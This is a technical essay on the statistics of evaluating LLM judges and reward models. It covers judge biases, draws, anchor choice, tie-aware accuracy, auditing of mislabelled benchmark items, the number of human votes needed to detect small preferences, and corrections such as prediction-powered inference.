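This calculation shows how surprising a flip is, not how far it moves a ranking. When every item meets every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows the number of wins, and any flip moves one win, whether the pair is close or far apart in quality. An error on a pair far apart in quality nearly always moves a win from the stronger item to the weaker one. Many such errors squeeze the scores together, and noise can then reorder them more easily. Random flips on close pairs go both ways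 and mostly cancel, and those that don't cancel tend to swap neighbors in the ranking.

Brocai and Becker tested the argument with simulated judges. They gave the items normally distributed strengths and drew human verdicts from the Bradley-Terry model. Every judge agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts, but the judges made their errors on different pairs. The more of a judge's errors fell on pairs far apart in strength, the less its ranking resembled the true one. The differences between judges were smaller when the judges chose at random on close pairs instead of disagreeing with people, and when overall agreement was higher. Since 60% is low for a capable judge, the effect is probably smaller on most leaderboards than in the simulation.

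They also tested six small judges on two sets of school texts. CLEAR contains reading passages that teachers compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people graded from 1 to 6. They took 200 texts from each set and showed the judges every pair in both orders. The table gives the results for CLEAR. "Close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in human scores, and ranking accuracy is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

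| Judge | Same verdict after a swap, close pairs | Same verdict after a swap, far pairs | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | .830 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | .825 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | .788 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | .755 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | .691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | .676 |

The two judges that ranked most accurately were less consistent on close pairs than three of the other four. Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of .897 with consistency on far pairs and .245 with consistency on close pairs. The second correlation was not statistically significant.

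Those correlations rest on 12 points, one for each of six judges on each of two sets of texts. When calculated separately for each set from the published results, the correlations for consistency on far pairs are .81 on CLEAR and .99 on ASAP. For consistency on close pairs, they are .03 on CLEAR but .83 on ASAP. Six judges are too few for a precise estimate, but the results on the ASAP essays don't support ignoring close pairs.

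School texts also differ from chatbot responses, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge. They chose these collections because each text has its own human score, which they could not find for leaderboard data. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If it always preferred the longer text, it would give the same verdict in both orders on every pair, however close in quality.

### How a small bias reverses two models

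Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more when a leaderboard compares similar, strong models. Such a leaderboard has few far pairs, so its ranking depends on the close ones, and its readers mostly want to know the order of neighboring models. The grader's errors on close pairs must then be random to cancel out.

Suppose readers prefer model A's responses to model B's 52% of the time, a gap of 0.08 in log-odds. B writes longer responses, and the judge adds 0.2 to the longer response's score. This changes the gap to 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12, so A wins 47% of the judge's comparisons. The table shows the chance that A finishes ahead of B under this judge and under one that has no length bias but reverses 20% of its verdicts at random.

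| Comparisons | Accurate judge | 20% of verdicts reversed at random | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 59% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 78% | 3% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 99% | under 1% |

The random flips increase the number of comparisons needed to find the right order, whereas with the length bonus, more comparisons make the wrong order more certain. The same bonus would hardly matter if the other model were much weaker. If A led model C by 3, a bonus of 0.2 for C would reduce A's share of wins from 95% to 94%.

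A leaderboard can correlate very well with human votes across a wide range of models and still put the top two in the wrong order.

### Swapping the order

A preference for whichever response comes first is also a consistent bias, but the designer can balance it by putting each model's response first equally often. With the same two models and a judge that adds 0.5 to the first response's score, A wins 64.1% of the time when it comes first and 39.7% when it comes second. The average is 51.9%, almost exactly the true 52%.

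Gemma-3-4B is a real example of extreme position bias. On CLEAR, it kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the texts were swapped, and in the rest it chose the first text both times. With the two orders combined, its ranking was not significantly less accurate than GPT-5.4-nano's, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs. The verdicts Gemma-3-4B kept, mostly on far pairs, were enough to rank the texts about as well.

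Grading each pair in both orders doubles the number of grading calls, and it does not remove a preference for length or familiar phrasing, because a response keeps those features in either position. Controlling for these preferences requires either pairs in which the preferred feature appears equally often on each side of the comparison, or a correction estimated from human votes.

### What a draw means

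Leaderboards that allow draws usually treat them as evidence that the two models are equally good. In the Elo system, a draw moves the two ratings toward each other. If a model is 200 points ahead, its expected score is 0.76, and with a common update size of 32 points it loses about 8 points for a draw. This is reasonable in chess, but if the prompt is a question about the capital of France, both models will answer correctly, and the draw is little evidence of which is stronger.

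In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four rating systems with and without updates for draws. They used three sets of user votes from Chatbot Arena, covering text, search and images, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicted each outcome from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings.

Predictions improved in 11 of the 12 combinations when the systems skipped updates on draws, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain for each of the four systems was small, between 0.5% and 3%. For Elo on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come merely from using less data.

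The researchers then looked for what predicts a draw. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated least difficult and 1.35 times as likely on those rated least subjective. The difference between the two models' own ratings had almost no effect, except that draws were slightly less common in the tenth of votes where that difference was largest.

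Models with similar ratings can give responses that differ clearly in quality. Two models can have equal ratings because each wins clearly on half the prompts. Conversely, two very different models can give equally good answers to an easy question. The length bias in the example above distorts the rankings whether or not the responses are close in quality, as long as it changes enough verdicts.

Users declared fewer draws on the prompts rated most subjective than on other prompts, possibly because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions, as Tang and colleagues suggest. When two creative responses, such as metaphors, are equally good, users may therefore split between them more often than they declare a draw. The data can't confirm this because each pair of responses received only one vote. The difficulty and subjectivity ratings also come from a model.

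Ignoring draws when rating models is a crude remedy. A draw on a prompt that usually separates models is better evidence that two models are equal than a draw on a trivial prompt. A rating system could therefore estimate how often each kind of prompt produces draws and adjust its rating updates to match. A test of judges should keep the draws, since a draw is direct evidence about the two responses even when it is weak evidence about the models.

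### Which model to compare against

Comparing every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 verdicts. Many leaderboards save money by comparing each model only with one fixed model, called the anchor, which reduces the total to about 16,000. The judge then never compares the other models' responses directly. Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor, and one model writes about a river and another about a weaver. If both beat the anchor's metaphor, they receive the same verdict, and the prompt doesn't help rank the two models.

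In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of anchor affects model rankings. They used Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 500 difficult requests and 250 creative writing prompts, and had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models. They then checked how well the ranking from each possible anchor reproduced the ranking from all pairs.

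With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation was .96 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a model near the middle of the field, and .82 when it was o3, the strongest model. The weakest models also made poor anchors. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, comparisons with it on those prompts could not separate the other models.

The researchers call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. A leaderboard needs more prompts when fewer of them are informative. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, a standard test needs 617 informative prompts to detect the difference 80% of the time.

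| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, o3 Mini as anchor | All prompts, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to separate models that differ clearly, but not those in the first row. Using the size of each win as well as its direction lowered the number of prompts needed with an average anchor from 1,143 to about 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

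Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor that ranks in the middle of the models being compared. A leaderboard of strong models therefore needs a strong anchor, and the anchor has to change as the field improves. A trial on ten prompts was usually enough to identify the worst anchors. With three models or fewer, judging every pair takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor, and the judge sees the competing responses together.

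A better anchor brings the result closer to the judge's own full ranking, which may be wrong. The full ranking from DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of only .50 with the ranking from human votes, and the correlations for the other four judges ranged from .33 to .51. The share of informative prompts is useful for choosing among anchors once the judge is fixed, but not for comparing judges. A judge that picked one of the five possible verdicts at random would give two models different verdicts on 80% of prompts, a higher share than with any real anchor.

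### Choosing prompts that spread the responses

Benchmark designers can also reduce the number of close pairs by choosing prompts that some models handle much better than others. Brocai and Becker recommend this and warn against selecting prompts for difficulty alone. If a prompt is so hard that every model fails, the responses are as close in quality as when every model succeeds.

Keeping only the prompts that separate models makes a benchmark less representative of what users ask. Suppose users can't tell model A's responses from model B's on half of their requests and pick each equally often, while A wins 70% of the time on the other half. On a benchmark built only from the second half, A would win 70% of the time, although users prefer it 60% of the time overall. The benchmark would rank the models correctly but exaggerate how much a user would gain by switching to A. If most models already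 handle metaphors, recipes and short emails well, the benchmark would also leave out many of these requests.

Selecting prompts for a wide spread in response quality can also change how models rank. If model A is better at code and model B at creative writing, and code responses vary more in quality, this will favor A. And if the designer measures spread with a judge, they will select prompts on which that judge has strong preferences, including mistaken ones.

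A benchmark could use two sets of prompts: a set selected because the responses clearly differ, to rank the models efficiently, and a random sample of real requests, to show how often the difference between models matters. In benchmarks that test judges, the random sample would also help prevent easy pairs from inflating the accuracy figures.

### Giving credit for ties

Judge benchmarks that drop tied pairs can't reward a judge for recognising ties. Machine translation researchers had the same problem with their automatic metrics. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined data in which expert translators had marked the errors in each translation. Between 42% and 53% of pairs had equal human scores, and in most of those pairs neither translation had any errors.

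They proposed counting every pair and giving credit both for the right order and for a correct tie:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \text{correct ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose people give four translations the same score and each of two others a unique score. The six translations make 15 pairs, six of them tied. One metric predicts all the ties but reverses the last two translations, so it gets 14 of 15 pairs right, or 93%. Another never predicts a tie but orders the nine untied pairs correctly, so it gets 9 of 15, or 60%. Three older measures, all variants of Kendall correlation, gave the second metric a perfect score and the first only .78, because they excluded every pair that people had scored equally.

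Because reward models and many translation metrics rarely produce exact ties, Deutsch and colleagues introduced tie calibration to compare them fairly with graders that often do. The method treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε, tries the possible values of ε, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

The choice of measure changed the rankings considerably. Among 18 entries for English–German translation, a metric based on GPT-4 came first on one older measure, 15th on another, and sixth on accuracy with tie calibration. One of the older measures is undefined when a metric gives all translations of a sentence the same score, and the competition's average excluded those sentences. A metric could therefore raise its result by predicting ties wherever the translations were hard to rank.

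Accuracy with ties still needs a baseline. On the English–German data, a metric that called every pair a tie would score 53.4%, while the best real metric scored 60.5%. Reporting ties and ordered pairs separately shows how much of a metric's accuracy comes from ties. For each group, the benchmark would give the share of the grader's predictions that were right and the share of human judgments it matched. COMET-22, a well-regarded metric, was better at predicting ties than at ranking unequal translations.

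The threshold also doesn't transfer reliably from one year to the next. For English–German, using the previous year's ε changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English it worked badly, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. Choosing ε on the test data treats all graders equally, but it makes each one look better than it would with a threshold fixed in advance.

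A threshold also can't sort responses into groups of equals. With ε = 0.5 and scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. Metaphors are a further difficulty because nobody can count their errors, so the benchmark would have to define ties from votes. Tie calibration would then treat pairs where voters have no preference the same as pairs where their preferences are split.

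### Reporting accuracy by the size of the gap

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between judges. The table shows two invented judges on a benchmark with equal numbers of close, medium and far pairs, with each pair labelled by one randomly chosen reader. The last column shows the best possible accuracy.

| Readers' preferences | Judge A | Judge B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 50% | 55% | 55% |
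| 70–30 | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| 95–5 | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| All pairs | 71% | 71% | 73% |

Overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either judge. Judge A would be the better choice for ranking models of very different quality, because it makes no avoidable errors on pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Judge B orders similar responses better, which matters more when choosing among several good responses from one model.

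The table doesn't show how A reaches 50% on close pairs. A could be guessing, or it could always be choosing the longer response, which would also give 50% if length is unrelated to quality. Always choosing the longer response would distort a ranking more than guessing would. A benchmark should therefore also report how often a judge picks the longer response in close pairs, and report the same for any other feature that might bias its choices.

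Reporting results by the quality gap between responses requires a measure of that gap, and most judge benchmarks have only one label per pair. Brocai and Becker suggest collecting human rankings of several responses to each prompt where possible. Otherwise, annotators could rate how close each pair is, or benchmark designers could treat disagreement among annotators as a sign of closeness. Nobody has shown that people estimate closeness reliably, and disagreement also depends on how much annotators' tastes differ, so Brocai and Becker don't recommend a particular measure.

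Coarse human scores cause a smaller problem. In 28% of the ASAP pairs, both essays had the same grade, although one may have been slightly better. When the researchers removed those pairs before building the rankings, every judge's ranking accuracy rose by .01 to .06. Removing tied pairs helps for ranking essays, but it would be a mistake in a benchmark that tests whether judges recognise equality.

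### Labels that hide a good alternative

All these measures depend on the labels being right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to check seven benchmarks, four of them for judges and reward models. The method comes from educational testing. Normally, stronger students are more likely to choose the answer on the key. If the best students choose it less often than the weak ones, the key may be wrong.

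For each item, they fitted a curve for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here θ is the model's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the curve changes, c is roughly the chance of agreeing by luck, and d is the probability that an extremely able model agrees. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve matched the answers better.

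The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, about 5%. Excluding items that were a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong label, according to GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for each answer. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when the item was a matter of taste. The evidence is also partly circular, since strong models helped decide whether strong models were right, and they can share errors. The method flagged six questions from a science test written and checked by experts, although those answer keys may well be correct.

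In one flagged item from the original RewardBench, the model must act as a mountain climber at the summit of Everest and describe the view and its emotions. The response labelled better opens with "As an AI, I don't have emotions" and then speculates about how a climber might feel. The other response is written in the climber's voice. Land and Bikel class this as a wrong label because only the second response follows the prompt. RewardBench took responses from two models with very different win rates and marked the stronger model's response as better. Its manual check evidently missed this case.

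Another RewardBench item asks for a slogan for an environmental organisation. The response labelled as better is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the alternative is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". The choice is a matter of taste, so labelling either one as better would be wrong. Yet a judge that declared a tie or preferred the more poetic slogan would be marked wrong. Since the method flagged this item, stronger models must have tended to choose the poetic slogan, perhaps because they share a preference that readers may not.

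A judge can even be marked wrong for correctly preferring the longer response. RM-Bench pairs a short, correct response with a long, flawed one to catch judges that favor length and formatting, but some of its short responses are too short to be useful. One prompt asks how to make escargot. The response labelled better is a one-sentence summary of the recipe, while the other gives ingredients, quantities and cooking times. Every general-purpose model in the audit chose the full recipe. The method flagged 32% of the fitted chat items in the hardest version of RM-Bench, so low accuracy there is weak evidence of a bias toward length.

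In some pairs, neither response was better. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the models' most common answer was a tie or invalid. In one of these items, the two responses prove in nearly the same words that a function is even, and 100 of 108 models rated them a tie, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

A grader can score well by agreeing with bad labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as bad on preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Its answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Skywork has not released the training data for this version.

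The audit probably finds reversed labels more easily than pairs of equally good responses. If two metaphors are equally good and the models have no shared taste, both strong and weak models will choose each about half the time. The curve will be flat and give little reason to flag the item. A designer could find such pairs by allowing ties and looking for items that many judges call a tie, or on which their choices stay near 50–50 at every level of ability. Readers would then have to confirm that the responses are equally good before the benchmark accepted either one as correct.

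## Why more human annotation does not settle the question

Researchers define "equally good" by what people think, but asking more people doesn't necessarily settle whether two responses are equal. The number of votes needed rises steeply as the responses get closer in quality, and more votes don't remove doubts about what the votes mean. In discussing their study's limitations, Jiang and colleagues call for reliable automatic evaluation of equal-quality responses "beyond human annotation", though they don't say why human annotation falls short.

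### How many people it takes to see a small difference

With 25 raters per response, as in Infinity-Chat, two average ratings must differ by more than about 0.55 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. This assumes that people's ratings of a response have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The standard error of each average, which is how far it would typically move if different people had taken part, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, or 1/√25 = 0.2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 points, and the threshold is 1.96 times that.

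So if the river metaphor averages 4.3 and the weaver metaphor 3.9, 25 ratings of each are not enough to show that readers in general prefer the river. Even a true difference of 0.55, which is right at the threshold for significance, would be detected only about half the time. A 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 would require about 525 ratings per response, and a difference of 0.1 would require about 2,100. Having the same people rate both responses helps somewhat, because a generous rater raises both scores.

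Comparing many responses at once adds false positives. If all 15 responses to a prompt were equally good, about five of their 105 pairs would still show a statistically significant difference by chance.

For votes between two responses, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple approximation:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here n is the number of votes needed and δ is the distance between the true share of the vote and 50%. The constant comes from requiring a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. Halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed.

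| True split | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 263 |
| 55–45 | 1,051 |
| 52–48 | 6,570 |
| 51–49 | 26,300 |

With 25 votes per pair, at least 18 must go to the same response for the result to be significant. By Lee's formula, 25 votes are enough to reliably detect a preference only if the split is about 82–18 or more lopsided.

These figures count only readers who pick a winner. In the invented vote table at the start, 68% of readers saw no difference between the two responses in the indifferent pair, so collecting 1,051 decisive votes on such a pair would take about 3,300 readers.

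The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If something such as the wording of the instructions pushes many voters the same way, their votes have a small correlation ρ, and n votes carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.001, that number never exceeds 1,000, however many people vote, and 1,000 independent votes are slightly too few to detect a 55–45 preference. Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena and found no effect. But for any two models, almost every vote was on a different prompt, so the check had almost no data to work with.

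### Close models are not close responses

Lee applied the formula to existing votes. On Chatbot Arena, six of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes each (17.6%) were within 10 percentage points of an even split. Their median distance from even was 7.2 points, which takes 506 votes to detect. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts on which people also compared models, three of 15 pairs were within 10 points of even. Their median distance was 3.7 points, which takes 1,878 votes to detect.

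The 17.6% refers to pairs of models. Evenly matched models can still give responses of very different quality, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many pairs of responses are close. Votes are also easier to collect for models, since a vote on any prompt counts toward the total. Each pair of responses needs its own votes, because a vote on two metaphors about time can't be used to compare two advertisements for car detailing.

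Lee's analysis of Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on generated images, comes closer to the question because it keeps each prompt separate. Of 5,016 comparisons between two models' images for one prompt, 14.2% had votes within 10 points of an even split. This figure is rough because some of the comparisons had only ten votes. With ten votes, a truly even pair falls outside that range about a third of the time, and a 70–30 pair falls inside it equally often.

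Distributing the votes more cleverly would not reduce the number needed by much. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread evenly over many types of prompts, no way of distributing votes does much better than sampling the types in proportion to their frequency. A two-stage method, which collects a few votes on every type and then concentrates on the most informative types, raised the average chance of detecting a difference on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%.

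Choosing different prompts helps more than collecting more annotations. Preferences between the same two models varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, and Lee credits MT-Bench's curated prompts with making differences easier to detect. Such prompts are useful for ranking models, but they would remove the close pairs needed to study how people judge responses of similar quality.

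### Showing that two responses are equal

Suppose 25 readers split 13–12 between the river and the weaver. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the vote is consistent with anywhere from about 34% to 70% of all readers preferring the river. Lee warns against treating such results as evidence of equality, since they often mean only that there were too few votes.

To show equality, a researcher has to use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful difference and checks whether the data rule it out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the researcher then tests the claim that the river's true share is 45% or less and the claim that it is 55% or more. If the votes rule out both at the 5% level, the true share lies within the margin. In practice,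 the researcher checks that the 90% confidence interval falls entirely between 45% and 55%.

When the true split is exactly even, the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of passing is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}080$$

Showing that two responses are equal to within 5 points takes about as many votes as detecting a 55–45 preference. Twenty-five votes are too few, because the confidence interval extends about 16 points on either side of the result.

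Pairs that are nearly but not exactly even need more votes. If the true split is 52–48, 1,080 votes are enough to show that it falls within the margin only 63% of the time, and raising that to 90% takes about 2,400 votes. With a stricter margin of 2 points, even a pair split exactly 50–50 would need about 6,800.

Allowing ties can reduce the number of votes the test needs, because results vary less when each vote for "no difference" counts as half a vote for each side. The indifferent pair, with 68% ties, would need only about 350 votes, while the split pair, with 4%, would still need about 1,040. But the result is also weaker, because the 32% of readers who have a preference could be divided as unevenly as 65–35 without moving the overall average outside the margin.

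Statistics also can't determine how small a difference in preference must be to count as equality, because that depends on how the verdict will be used. Someone choosing one metaphor for a speech could ignore a 55–45 preference, but it would matter in a training run that rewards the preferred response thousands of times.

### What it would cost

Infinity-Chat contains 26,070 open-ended prompts. Collecting 1,050 votes on one pair of responses per prompt would take about 27 million votes. Jiang and colleagues collected 12,500 votes on pairs. At one minute per vote, including reading time, the full set would take about 456,000 hours and cost about $6.8 million at $15 an hour, excluding recruitment and checks. Longer responses would raise the cost in proportion to the reading time.

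A large AI company could pay that once, but it would cover only one pair of responses per prompt. Labelling all 105 pairs among 15 responses to each prompt would take 2.9 billion votes and cost about $720 million.

If collection stops once a preference is clear, a pair that splits 90–10 needs fewer than 20 votes instead of 1,050. This reduces the number of votes only for pairs that were already easy to judge, and close pairs still need as many as before.

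Human labels also become outdated, because each one applies only to the two responses that were compared, and a new model's responses have no labels. The old labels can still be used to test a new grader on old responses, but the results may not carry over if newer models write in a different style. The problem is worse during reinforcement learning, because the model being trained produces new responses at every step.

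### What a precise average leaves out

Even if a developer collected 1,050 votes on every pair, the average would not distinguish indifference from a split preference, so the developer would have to keep the full distribution of votes.

Even the distribution of votes can be ambiguous. In Infinity-Chat, the middle option on the voting form was that the two responses "are similar / it's hard to tell which one is better". A reader who finds the river and weaver responses equally good would choose it, but so might a reader who finds them very different and can't decide. Only the first reader is indifferent in the ordinary sense. Two separate options would distinguish them at no extra cost.

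The result also depends on who votes. The Infinity-Chat form had a field for an ID from Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants. These participants judged how well responses met the goals of other people, who had written the requests in real conversations with chatbots. The owner of a car-detailing business might prefer a different advertisement than the participants do. More votes from the same group make its average more precise but do not bring it closer to another group's average.

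The quality of paid crowd work is also in doubt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites earlier research that found crowd workers less reliable than experts or people rating in a laboratory. In one study it cites, by Kumar and colleagues, language models judged empathy in text chats better than crowd workers did. It is less obvious that experts should judge metaphors. If poets prefer the weaver and most other readers prefer the river, neither group is wrong, and the people who will read the responses should choose between them.

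Arawjo also points to a growing problem of crowd workers using AI tools without permission. Suppose readers are evenly split between the two metaphors, but 20% of voters paste them into a chatbot that always picks the river. The vote would be 60–40, and collecting more votes would only make that wrong figure look more certain. Automatic judges would also seem to agree with people more than they do, because some of the "human" votes came from a similar model.

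People may also change their minds. A 50–50 vote could come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or from readers who have no stable preference and choose more or less at random. A single vote from each person can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again some weeks later would. Nearly everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, and only about half would in the second. So when a form doesn't allow ties, a few hundred repeat votes could be more informative than thousands of votes from new people.

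### Correcting a grader with a few human labels

Given the cost of human votes, an attractive compromise is to have a grader score everything and use a small number of human labels to correct it. One such method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. To estimate the average human rating of a large set of responses, it works as follows:

1. The grader scores all N responses.
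2. People rate a random sample of n of them.
3. The researcher calculates how much the human ratings differ from the grader's scores on that sample, on average.
4. The researcher adds this difference to the grader's average over all N responses.

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 metaphors an average score of 4.1. People rate 50 of them and give an average of 3.6, while the judge's average on the same 50 is 4.0. The judge's scores are 0.4 too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 4.1 − 0.4 = 3.7. This is higher than the human average of 3.6 because, going by the judge's scores, the 50 metaphors were a little worse than the rest.

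The correction works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the judge. Arawjo simulated a judge that favored longer responses and used it to compare two versions of a writing tool, one of which wrote shorter and better text. The judge's raw scores showed no difference between the versions. Correcting them with human ratings of 15 responses from each version put the better one an estimated 1.43 points ahead on a 25-point scale, close to the true gain of 1.5.

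How much the grader's scores add depends on ρ, the correlation between them and the human labels. The n labels are worth as much as a larger number of labels used alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

If the grader's scores are unrelated to the labels, ρ is zero and adding the scores to the n labels makes the estimate no more precise. If ρ² is 0.5 and N is very large, the estimate is as precise as one from 2n labels alone.

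Arawjo built the method into evalstats, a free statistics package, and tested it on 860 essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had scored all of them. The raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics. Six language models also scored the essays, and their averaged scores matched the human ones closely enough to count as "substantial agreement" on a commonly used scale. But a standard test on the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics, because the models were too generous to essays on one topic and slightly too harsh on another.

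Correcting the scores with 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false difference. Because ρ² was 0.42, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 47 human labels alone. The correction therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by 17 per topic, but it required running six judges on every essay. Using the 30 labels alone would have avoided the false finding equally often, but would have been less likely to detect a real difference.

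### Why the gain shrinks on close pairs

Arawjo recommends combining human and model scores only when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about .63). Below 0.2 (a correlation of about .45), the model's scores add too little to be worth using. Most of the graders in *Artificial Hivemind* fall below even 0.2. The table applies the formula to their correlations with human ratings on all 750 responses and on the 598 most similar ones. It assumes the best case, in which the grader scores an unlimited number of responses.

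| Grader | Correlation, all responses | 30 labels are worth | Correlation, similar responses | 30 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model | .46 | 38 | .35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | .43 | 37 | .28 | 32 |
| Average of six reward models | .33 | 34 | .21 | 31 |

The reward models had a correlation of .10 in the narrowest subsets, and at that level 30 labels are worth 30.3. Range restriction causes much of the drop in correlation, but the formula gives the same result whatever the cause. Each label in this table is an average of 25 ratings. A single person's rating is noisier, so it correlates less with the grader and the gain is even smaller.

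Better graders would help more. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of .70 with the reference scores for responses to the same prompt. If its scores correlated that strongly with human labels, 30 human labels combined with them would be worth up to 59 labels alone.

For a single pair of responses, even an excellent grader can't reduce the number of human votes needed. Prediction-powered inference gains precision because the grader's scores correlate with the human labels across items. When 1,050 people vote on the same two metaphors, the grader makes only one prediction for all of them, so its scores can't explain why one voter chose the river and another the weaver. Arawjo describes the same problem in studies that replace participants with simulated ones. If the simulation gives the same answer for every participant, it adds nothing to the real data.

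The method can therefore estimate averages over many pairs, such as how often people prefer one model to another, but it can't show that a particular pair is equal. Any fault in the labels also affects its estimates, and Arawjo notes that it "cannot manufacture agreement where none exists".

### Predicting human votes from a judge's output

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, take a different approach and predict how people would vote on each pair. Their model, called Bridge, assumes that every pair has a hidden score Z for how strongly people prefer B to A. The chances of the three possible verdicts depend on Z and two cutoffs, α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub>:

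$$P(A) = \sigma(\alpha_1 - Z), \quad P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\alpha_2 - Z) - \sigma(\alpha_1 - Z), \quad P(B) = 1 - \sigma(\alpha_2 - Z)$$

When the two cutoffs are equally far from zero, this is the Rao–Kupper model of ties described earlier, with log θ as their distance from zero. The judge's verdicts follow the same kind of formula, but the judge's hidden score is a multiple of the human score plus an adjustment for features such as length or creativity.

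To fit the model, a researcher finds the probability that the judge gives each verdict, either from its output probabilities or by running it many times. The researcher converts these probabilities into the judge's hidden score, then uses human labels to learn how that score and the chosen features translate into human verdicts.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with six judges and 20 to 320 human labels, without extra features. On average, the corrected predictions matched human verdicts better than the judges' raw output did, on both Chatbot Arena votes and BigGen Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. Their advantage over plain logistic regression was clear only on BigGen Bench.

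They then added features to see where judges and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than users did for length and for creative, engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The differences were not significant on technical prompts, though that test had less data, so the difference over creativity may matter most for open-ended prompts with no answer key. These results are associations, and a language model supplied some of the feature scores, including those for creativity.

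The result for length is compatible with the evidence that graders favor long responses, because a grader can favor them less than human voters do. Removing the grader's preference for length would then make it worse at predicting human votes. Predicting votes well does not settle whether a developer should want a grader to share the voters' preference.

Bridge needs far fewer labels than collecting 1,050 votes on every pair would. But like the Rao–Kupper model, it can't distinguish indifference from a split preference, and its predictions for an individual pair depend on how well its assumptions hold. Prediction-powered inference gives a valid average even if the grader is badly wrong, as long as people label a random sample. A researcher could use Bridge to improve a judge's scores, then use a separate set of labels to correct the average of those scores.

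### What human annotation can settle

A few annotators are enough to detect a large difference. Twenty-five votes are plenty for a pair that splits 90–10, and they are often enough to distinguish indifference from a split preference. If 17 of 25 readers see no difference, the true share is probably between 48% and 83%, whereas if only one does, it is probably below 20%. These ranges are wide, but they don't overlap. Distinguishing indifference from a split preference is much easier than determining whether the remaining votes are exactly balanced, and arguably more useful for deciding how a reward model should treat the pair.

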